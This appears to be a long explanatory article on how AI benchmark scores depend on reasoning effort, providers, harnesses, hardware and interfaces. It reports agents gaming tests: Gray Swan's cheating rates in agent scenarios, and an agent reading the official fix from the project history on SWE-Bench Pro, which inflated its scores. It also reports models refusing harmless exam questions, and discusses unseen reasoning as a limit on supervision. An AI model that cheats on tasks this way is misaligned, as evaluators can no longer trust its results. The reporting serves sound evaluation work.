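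The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the failed questions and sort them by cause. It found 132 cases where a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them (84%) came from the five smallest models. These models made more errors of every kind, but they gave only about 59% of all wrong answers, so they seem to have had particular trouble carrying out steps correctly. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Rereading could catch this kind of mistake, because the correct result is already in the text.

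These labels are approximate because a model that took the exam assigned them and people only spot-checked them. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

The larger model didn't always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, from the middle of Google's range, scored 85.8%, while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%, and the higher-tier Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%. Neither difference is statistically significant by Wang's rule of thumb for comparing models on the same questions. Refusals also explain most of the gap between the two Claude models. They lowered Opus's score on the strict measure by 4.4 points, although Opus gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Sonnet (7.1% of tries compared with 7.4%).

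The version of a model can matter as much as its size. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, up from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The mid-sized GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%, slightly more than the older flagship GPT-6 Astra.

### Low and high reasoning effort

More reasoning made a big difference to some models and almost none to others. These are the scores on family pass^4, with the average number of reasoning tokens per answer:

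| Model | Lowest effort tested | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0% (0 tokens) | 44.7% (3,473 tokens) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% (32 tokens) | 67.6% (6,340 tokens) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% (14 tokens) | 92.4% (204 tokens) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% (29 tokens) | 80.5% (6,616 tokens) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% (252 tokens) | 63.0% (5,162 tokens) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% (787 tokens) | 85.8% (9,852 tokens) |

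Someone asking a question once would see a smaller effect from effort than the strict measure shows. On single tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 55.0% to 83.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 79.3% to 91.7%. These are still large improvements on questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

A little reasoning may provide most of the benefit. At low effort, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote about 1,000 reasoning tokens and scored 36.6%, which is 78% of the way from its score with no reasoning tokens to its score at high effort.

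With more reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of answering a question correctly in all four tries rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its chance of getting at least one of the four right stayed at 97.9%. So the extra reasoning made the model reliable on questions it could already answer some of the time, but made little or no difference to the few it kept getting wrong.

At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon still wrote 787 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 29 for Carbon. Two models set to "low" can therefore run under quite different conditions. Neon's flat result across the two settings doesn't show how it would do with no reasoning.

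The number of reasoning tokens doesn't fully explain how much a model's score drops at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 752 reasoning tokens at low effort, three times as many as Opus 5.5, but scored 30.7 points lower than at its highest setting, while Opus lost only 2 points. Companies also count tokens differently, so comparisons between models from different companies, such as Google and OpenAI, are less reliable.

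A stronger model can also make up for having no reasoning trace. Gemini 4 Argon scored 56.7% at low effort with no reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at high effort. Argon may still have written out some steps in its visible answers.

### Why effort helped less with pictures

Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, such as editing strings or following a rule about which letters to use, fell 42.4 points, from 97.5% at high effort to 55.1% at low effort. Its score on vision tasks, such as counting objects or following arrows, fell only 3.1 points, from 69.9% to 66.8%. Effort made even less difference to Gemini 4 Argon's vision score, which was 66.7% at high effort and 66.9% with no reasoning tokens.

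Across the 18 models, the higher setting raised scores by an average of about 23 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and about 4 points on vision. Eight models did somewhat worse on vision at the higher setting, but with only 51 vision families, chance could explain most of those drops.

This is probably because the two kinds of task go wrong at different points. Sorting a list or editing a string takes several steps that depend on each other, so writing them down helps, as it did in the cups problem. When a model counts keys on a ring, it may miss one that is partly hidden behind another, and more reasoning from the wrong count won't reveal the missing key. *ThinkWise* (2026) uses the term "perception error" for cases where a model misreads an image and bases its reasoning on the mistake.

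The causes of the wrong answers support this explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of them to misreading images. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In 173 of the 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

A model can't always fix these mistakes by looking at the picture again. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that re-examined an image and still failed to correct its first impression. The paper argues that another look is unlikely to help when the part of the model that processes images is too weak to pick up the detail.

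*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) suggests that putting an image into words loses some of the detail. A person can follow one winding line through a tangle by eye, but a model describes the route in words and often switches to another line where the two cross. The largest Qwen3-VL model did slightly better with reasoning on the paper's test of basic visual skills, scoring 22.2% in its thinking version and 19.5% in its ordinary one.

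Other studies show that the effect of reasoning depends on the visual task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared 12 open models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the average score across tasks by only 0.9 points, but it raised the score for counting colours by 13.9 points and lowered the score for judging volume by 8.9 points. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that as a model's reasoning went on, accuracy on some benchmarks fell by more than 2% from its peak. The harm was greatest on tasks that depend heavily on vision.

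In *PerceptionComp* (2026), on the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily as its reasoning budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. That test asks questions about videos that require the model to combine several observations. Reasoning should help there for the same reason it helps with text, provided the model sees each detail correctly.

This explanation doesn't fit every model in Google's exam. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained about 20 points on vision at their highest setting, and it isn't clear why they improved so much more than the others.

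Effort can also change which tasks a model seems weak at. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 90.2% on vision. At low effort, it did worse on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks, scoring 57.2% compared with 83.7% on vision. The researchers found that most errors were visual when they ran models at the highest effort they tested, but someone using the same models at low effort would see many more mistakes with text.

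### How refusals and truncated answers counted

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer against the answer key. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed a sample of the answers marked wrong, covering every question that each model had failed, and judged about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible.

Humanity's First Exam also gave no credit when a model refused to answer, when a safety filter blocked the response, or when the model reached its output limit before answering. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring reliability, since a user with a harmless question still gets no answer, but less sense for measuring whether the model could have answered.

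The choice made little difference in practice. Of the 5,823 failed tries, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were truncated. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the most truncated answers, at 2.0% of its tries, spread across 14.7% of the families.

When the researchers counted every refusal, truncation and technical error as correct, Claude Fable 5.1 gained the most, at 5.0 points. Only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places: GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. This method probably overstates the effect of missing answers, because some of them would have been wrong. GPT-6 Luna had no refusals or truncated answers, so its 25.6% came entirely from wrong answers.

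## One model name, several systems: small variants, providers and interfaces

Google's exam listed GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra separately, so readers can see which model made the mistakes. Other results are harder to trace to one model. A study may test a small variant in place of a larger model, or average their scores and report the result under the family name. The same model's answers can also change with the company that hosts it, the hardware it runs on, or the app used to access it.

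### A small model in the "no reasoning" row

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tests whether language models reason equally well in different languages. Claude and GPT-5.1 answered 25 multiple-choice mathematics and reading questions from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. Each model answered every question five times per language at each reasoning setting, which makes 5,375 answers per model and setting. These results are for the official translations, and the token figures are the paper's totals divided by 5,375.

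| Setting | Claude model | Claude's score | Tokens per answer | GPT-5.1's score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Haiku 4.5 | 87.5% | 525 | 78.9% | 11 |
| Low | Opus 4.5 | 94.6% | 96 | 93.7% | 108 |
| Medium | Opus 4.5 | 96.2% | 148 | 94.7% | 267 |
| High | Opus 4.5 | 96.6% | 420 | 95.7% | 690 |

GPT-5.1 produced all four of its own scores. Claude's score for "none" came from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5. The paper discloses this and gives a reason, which is that Opus 4.5 "does not support disabling reasoning effort". But a reader who looks only at "none" and "high" would conclude that reasoning is worth 9.1 points to Claude, and that figure has two parts:

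Opus at high − Haiku at none = (gain from reasoning for Opus) + (lead of Opus over Haiku without reasoning)

To separate them, the study would have needed a score for Opus at "none", which it doesn't have.

The token counts suggest that the difference between the models explains the larger part of the score gap. At low effort, Opus wrote less than a fifth as much as Haiku did in the "none" condition and still scored 7.1 points higher. Haiku, a small model, wrote more per answer in that condition than Opus did at high effort, because the prompt for Claude asked for reasoning inside tags, followed by a letter. The prompt for GPT-5.1 asked only for the letter, so with "none" it answered almost at once.

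The swap also seems to have been unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Opus 4.5 runs without thinking unless the developer turns it on, and it accepts requests that explicitly turn thinking off. AWS's *Extended thinking* (January 2026), a manual for Amazon's cloud service, also lists Opus 4.5 among the models on which the user enables thinking.

The confusion may arise because Anthropic has two controls where OpenAI has one. The thinking setting determines whether Claude writes a separate trace before its answer. The effort setting influences how much Claude writes in total, including the visible answer, and Anthropic's *Effort* explains that it works with or without thinking. The lowest effort level is "low", so someone used to OpenAI's scale would not find "none" there.

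Sapenov and Savelka kept other settings at their defaults and don't mention turning thinking on. They also remark that Claude "displays all the tokens". Opus may therefore have had thinking off at every level. If so, its scores labelled low, medium and high are all no-thinking scores, but the study still lacks a score for Opus answering with only a letter, as GPT-5.1 did at "none".

Haiku's scores affect the paper's overall comparison, in which Claude averages 92.3% and GPT-5.1 averages 89.5%. Those averages cover five settings, and Haiku stood in for Opus in two of them: "none", and "none" with the prompt written twice. On the three settings where Opus answered, Claude averages 95.8% and GPT-5.1 averages 94.7%, so Claude's lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.1. All these gaps depend on few questions. Across all settings, almost all of Claude's mistakes came from the nine hardest questions,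 where it got 80% right, compared with over 99% on the 16 easier ones.

Researchers who want to test current Claude models without thinking have a better reason to substitute Haiku 5.5 for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Those two models reject any request to turn thinking off, while Haiku 5.5 accepts it at high effort or below. The results still apply only to Haiku.

### One open model, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between providers.

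Many of the differences came from faults in the providers' service. AtlasCloud and Mancer sometimes returned empty or cut-off replies, although the model had not reached its token limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower token limits than they advertised, even when Epoch AI requested a higher one. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on these questions, so Epoch AI had to drop the providers that didn't allow that many. A few replies timed out after ten minutes.

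Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a model would get a share a of the questions right, and a share e of its requests fail for reasons unrelated to the question, its measured score is

a × (1 − e)

If lost requests count as wrong answers, a model that would otherwise score 75% would get 69% through a provider that loses 8% of requests. On a chart, the model would look weaker than it is. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers. For its regular benchmark results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before publishing a score.

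Epoch AI reached some providers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. The correct effort setting for gpt-oss-120b didn't get through to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the model gains nothing from more reasoning. Comparing token counts is an easy way to check for this fault. If a model writes about as much at "low" as at "high", the setting probably isn't working.

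Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI explains that new releases often have bugs that companies fix over time. People most want independent scores when a model has just come out, which is also when these bugs are most likely to affect the scores.

Even the format of the request can affect the score. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, the Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard format that most providers accept. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies would like testers to use the interface with the higher score, but an outsider can check the figures by running the same test both ways.

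### Harnesses and hardware

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands, reading the output and trying again. It can use only the tools its harness provides. Epoch AI found that the harness matters more than any other choice in setting up this type of test, especially for weaker models. Differences as large as the 11% and 15% on SWE-bench Verified could easily reverse the ranking of two models tested in different harnesses.

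An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system shut down any container that went over the recommended share, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard uses a service that enforces the limit less strictly.

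Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks, in the same harness, with six hardware allocations ranging from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

Extra hardware, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. System errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could solve problems in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

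On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing several large software packages. If the container has little memory, it runs out before these models write any of their solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves, which takes far less memory. Both approaches can work under a loose memory limit, but a tight one favors the second. Neither limit is wrong, though they test somewhat different skills.

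The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose problems need less memory. On 227 problems with ten tries each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw scores move in the same direction for several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. Leads under 3 points are common at the top of leaderboards for agents, and Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of them unless the hardware is documented and matched.

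### The same model through two clients

Companies put their models into apps and also sell developers direct access through an application programming interface (API). The app may add a long system prompt, a search tool, filters and its own default settings. A developer who uses the API gets less of this and has to supply the rest.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how much the route can affect a measurement. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and the model had to answer A or B. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the options swapped in half of the tries. If p is the share of answers that favour one particular side, the score for a dilemma is

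2 × |p − 0.5|

and the model's overall score is the average over the 18 dilemmas. A model that always takes the same side scores 1, and a model that splits evenly scores 0. Researchers often read a low score as a sign that a model has no strong commitment.

With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers and 0.66 through the API. The low score came largely from Opus tending to choose the same letter regardless of which option it labeled. In one dilemma, Opus answered B in all 20 tries with the options in one order and in all 20 with the options swapped. Averaged over both orders, those answers count as a perfect balance between the two values, although the model showed no sign of weighing them.

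Through the subscriber program, Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, compared with 7 through the API. A model with no preference would appear to do so on about six by chance. Turning reasoning on reduced the number to 4 and left the overall score about the same, at 0.64. Won and colleagues argue that the low score wasn't measuring values at all, though they don't treat the higher scores as Claude's true values either. They point out that an evaluator who had used only the subscriber program could have reported Opus 4.8 as neutral.

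### The dispute over voting answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, there was a public dispute over whether testers had used the app or the API. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots and AI search services. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained something wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

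In November, NPR reported Anthropic's reply that part of the test had used the developer interface and that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results from Claude's web version.

Companies had made the same objection in 2024. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, testers put questions about voting to five models through APIs, and experts rated the answers. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI app, not the bare Llama 2 model. Meta said the app referred users to official sources in most of its answers to the same questions. Google raised the objection too, according to Proof News' later *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

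The objection is reasonable in principle, because an app can supply facts that the model doesn't have. For example, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT receives registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local election officials. A test of the same model through the API could miss this information.

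But Anthropic's reply, as NPR reported it, raises only the possibility that missing safeguards affected the results. To judge how much they mattered, one would need to know which safeguards were off and how many answers they would have changed. A safeguard that adds a link to an official website, for instance, might leave a wrong deadline in the text above it. Anthropic could therefore be right that safeguards were missing even if, as the nonprofit says, the web version made as many mistakes.

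The nonprofit's answer addresses the objection directly, and its strength depends on how many questions the testers put to the web version. Suppose they asked 100 questions through each interface and found an error rate of about one in three both times. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √( 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ / 100 ) ≈ 0.13

The web version could then be 13 percentage points better or worse without the test reliably detecting it. With 1,000 questions each, the margin falls to about 4 points. In its October release, Innovating for the Public Good gives no separate results for the two interfaces and doesn't say which one it used for each service.

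The test is good evidence that the answers it collected were often wrong, which matters to anyone building a voter information service on the API, however the web version performs. It is weaker evidence about the error rate that ordinary Claude users faced, and weaker still about the ranking. Google's AI Overviews appear only in Google's search results, so the testers may have compared a bare model from one company with a finished product from another.

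Testing only the public apps would cause other problems, because companies change them without notice. During a voting study by the organisation States United, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for some queries and returned lists of links instead. States United's *AI and Elections* dates the change to around 2 February 2026 and reports that it affected election queries more than others. An API usually lets testers specify the exact model version. Running the same questions through both the apps and the API on the same day would have settled most of the dispute over Claude, at little extra cost.

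### Generations and previews

A family name such as Gemini also covers models of different ages. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A headline saying that Gemini cheats most of the time would misrepresent Neon, and quoting Neon's figure to reassure a company that uses Flash would be just as misleading.

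These two numbers also don't show that smaller models cheat more. Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line, but it is also a generation older than Neon, and Google may have changed how it trains its models in between. Separating the effect of size from that of generation would require testing a small Gemini 4 model or a larger Gemini 3.8 model on the same scenarios.

Scores can differ even under the same full model name. In December 2024 the ARC Prize organisation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. For 100 puzzles, the first run used about 33 million tokens and the second about 5.7 billion, roughly 170 times as many.

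OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, so many runs failed to return an answer that ARC Prize did not report a score. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview and that every setting of the released model used less computation. OpenAI had trained the preview, but not the released model, on part of the public ARC-AGI puzzles. The drop from the preview's 87.5% to 53% combines a change of model, a change of training data and a much smaller computation budget, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

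## Reasoning switched off, turned down and turned up

Effort settings allow a cleaner test than comparing o3 with its preview, because a tester can keep the model, the questions and the prompt the same and change only how much the model reasons.

### How models learn effort levels

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of what the reasoning trace contained. From this reward alone, the model learned to write intermediate steps, go back over them and correct itself.

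A reward like this puts no price on length. To create effort levels, developers can add one. In simplified form, the reward for an attempt becomes

R = c − λt

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of tokens, and λ is the price per token. Another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 1,000λ. If the training prompts carry the label "low" when λ is large and "high" when it is small, the model learns to write short traces after one label and long traces after the other.

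Developers use different methods in practice, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects what several of them have disclosed. Thinking Machines Lab comes closest to the formula, since it trained its open model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for going over a token budget set for each problem. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with different length penalties and then combined them into one model. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to follow an effort word in the system prompt. With Alibaba's Qwen3, software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.

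"High" can therefore mean quite different things on two models. This kind of training also rewards average success over many problems, so a model won't necessarily do better at "high" than at "low" on any particular question.

At a "low" effort level, the model tends to end its reasoning trace early and move on to the answer. A hard token limit stops the model even if it hasn't finished reasoning, though the software may then close the trace and make the model answer at once, which researchers call budget forcing. A trace cut off at 700 tokens may stop halfway through a calculation, whereas a model that ends its own trace at that length has usually reached a conclusion. Raising the effort level without raising the limit makes truncation more likely.

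### Skipping the trace

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to reason needs its reasoning trace. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It normally writes a trace inside a marked block, then a worked solution, then a final answer. The researchers filled the block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model continued straight to the worked solution.

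So the model still wrote out steps, much as Haiku 4.5 did in mmPISA-bench. But it no longer searched for a solution first, as a reasoning model does, by trying different approaches, checking them and abandoning the ones that fail.

The researchers tested the model with and without its reasoning trace on seven sets of problems in competition mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving. With no limit on length, skipping the trace barely affected the scores on the two theorem-proving sets and used about 70% fewer tokens. On the other five sets, the model generally did worse without the trace when it had a single try. The gap closed when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 16 to 64 tries was right.

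When both modes were limited to 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, an American school competition, the model scored 51.3% without its trace and 28.9% with it. The model's usual trace is far longer than 700 tokens. When it reached the limit, the software ended the trace and prompted it for a final answer, so the lower score probably reflects interrupted reasoning. With about 3,500 tokens, the normal mode, which includes the trace, was ahead again on single tries. This is good evidence that a small budget is better used for a worked solution than for the first part of a long trace, but much weaker evidence that models don't need to reason. The study didn't test a model trained to reason briefly, which would have been a useful third comparison at 700 tokens.

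Skipping the reasoning trace also leaves tokens for more attempts, and several short runs in parallel finish sooner than one long run. How much this helps depends on whether something can identify the right answer among the attempts. In the theorem-proving tests, the program Lean checked every proof, so one valid proof among many was enough. Short parallel runs matched the accuracy of a full-length run in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the tokens.

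Ordinary mathematics problems have no such checker, so Ma and colleagues chose between answers with a vote weighted by the model's confidence. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per run, at least one run without a reasoning trace was right on 53.7% of the problems, compared with 40.0% for runs in the normal mode. The vote picked the right answer on only 33.3% of the problems without a trace and 30.0% in the normal mode, a difference of one problem.

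### Answering with no written steps

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, went further and removed the worked solution. He instructed the model to answer immediately with just a number and included ten example questions with bare answers to show the format. For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

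On well-known problem sets, including past AIME papers, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without writing out any reasoning, and its success did not depend on how hard the problems were. That suggests it had memorised many of the answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 fairly easy problems from less familiar sources, mostly American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones. One problem is to find how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, without writing any steps, after being shown the problem five times.

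These are the results for Opus 4.5 on the whole set:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Problem once, number only | 45.2% |
| The same, with a false promise of filler text | 45.8% |
| Problem followed by counting from 1 to 300 | 51.0% |
| Problem written five times | 51.2% |
| 12,000 reasoning tokens allowed | 90.6% |

The six-point gain from repeating the problem is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). Repetition probably helps because a transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it. It processes the opening words of the first copy before it reaches the question, but by the second copy the whole problem is available for every word. Filler text has no useful content, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Promising filler without supplying it made almost no difference, so merely mentioning extra space doesn't explain the benefit.

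Neither trick lengthens the chain of computation the way a written step does, which is consistent with repetition adding six points and reasoning adding 45. Nobody has shown exactly how the models use the extra positions, and some can't use them. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no measurable gain. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% without either trick, 31.8% with counting to 100, and 68.3% with ten copies of the problem.

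Repeating the prompt mostly stops helping when a model is allowed to reason. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests with reasoning off, and neutral to slightly positive results with reasoning on. Reasoning models often repeat parts of the question in their reasoning traces, so they may already get most of the benefit.

Newer models can do more without writing out their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers 13 models, many of which again did better with filler text. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers without written steps and was right 98.5% of the time, or 100% with filler. The school method for this on paper requires working out 16 single-digit products and then adding them up. The study doesn't rank the models, partly because some companies don't let testers write the start of a reply.

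These tests are mainly used to judge how far people can supervise a model by reading its trace. To find out how much a model can work out unseen, a tester has to stop it from writing out its reasoning and look for the best score it can still reach. For Opus 4.5, 51.2% is therefore a better estimate than 45.2%. Given five copies of each problem, the model solved about half of those it had rated as taking a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

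The same figure badly understates what Opus 4.5 can do in mathematics. The model solves nine problems in ten with reasoning, and almost everyone who gives it a mathematics problem lets it write out its reasoning.

### From none to the maximum on exam questions

In practice, people use settings between no reasoning and the maximum. Sun and colleagues ran eight models across their effort levels on two question sets and two agent benchmarks, keeping each model's tasks, prompts and harness the same at every level. They left out "max" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much, so the highest setting tested for those models was "extra high".

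The question sets were AIME 2026, with 30 problems and ten tries at each, and GPQA-Diamond, with four tries at each of its 198 questions. Every model had up to 128,000 tokens per answer. These are some of the AIME scores:

| Model | None | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
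| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 95.3% |

For most of these models, the biggest improvement came from the first increase in reasoning. Terra gained 82 points from "none" to "low" and only seven more from "low" to the highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the same pattern on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

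In the "none" column, Terra scored 7.3% and Sonnet 5 scored 79.7%, yet at the top setting they were within a point of each other. A difference in mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Sonnet probably worked the problems out in its visible answer, while Terra wrote much less. That might also explain why Sonnet did better at "none" than at "low", where it may have written less in total. Greenblatt's method avoids this problem because the model has no room to write out steps.

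Reasoning effort mattered less on GPQA-Diamond. Terra scored 72.6% at "none", 86.1% at "low" and 89.8% at the highest setting, while Sol scored 82.4%, 91.0% and 93.1% respectively. This may be partly because science questions depend more on knowledge.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found a similar difference in 151 results from seven benchmarks. Each result was scored by dividing the gain from reasoning, in percentage points, by the ratio of tokens generated with reasoning to tokens generated without it. A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1. The average score was highest on AIME 2025 and also above 1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It was low on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

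Returns also shrank as effort rose. On GPQA-Diamond, moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra high effort added 0.3 points, and its ratio fell from 1.15 to 0.68. Wani and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the measure. A model that already scores 95% without reasoning has little left to gain, whatever the type of task, and the "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" versions of a closed model may differ in ways besides reasoning.

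### Agents gain less predictably

On tasks that take many steps, the scores rose less smoothly. Sun and colleagues gave each agent one run at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| Model | None | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not available | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
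| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

The researchers point out tasks that a model solved at lower effort but failed at higher effort. When effort rose from high to extra high, for example, Sol failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. A user with one run would have experienced these losses, but they don't show that the extra effort did harm. If the two settings were equally good, 13 changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to five about 58% of the time.

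Even if nobody changed the setting, a model would lose some tasks, meaning it would solve them on one run and fail them on the next. If its chance of solving a task is p, its chance of losing that task is p(1 − p). Across 20 tasks that it solves half the time, it would lose five and gain five on average. To check this, Sun and colleagues ran a separate programming benchmark four times and found losses at rates comparable to chance. They therefore describe the losses as observed reversals and don't claim that the model had become worse at those tasks.

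Their results on SWE-Bench Pro show a more serious problem with reading effort scores. This benchmark asks an agent to fix faults in real software, and the original version leaves the project's history where the agent can find it, including the official fix. At low effort, Sol read the fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks. At extra high effort, it did so on 75.0%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's results changed as follows:

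| Version of SWE-Bench Pro | Low | Extra high |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed, internet restricted | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The whole 16-point gain, which would otherwise have looked like better programming, disappeared in the corrected version. With 44 tasks and one run each, the test could have missed a moderate real gain, and some models did improve with more effort. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at maximum. But all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top setting when they could no longer reach the fix.

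More effort also costs more on tasks that don't need it. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The agent reasoned more at each step and took about twice as many steps, rereading its growing record of the work each time. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either, because the model could end up making more calls. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, so running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

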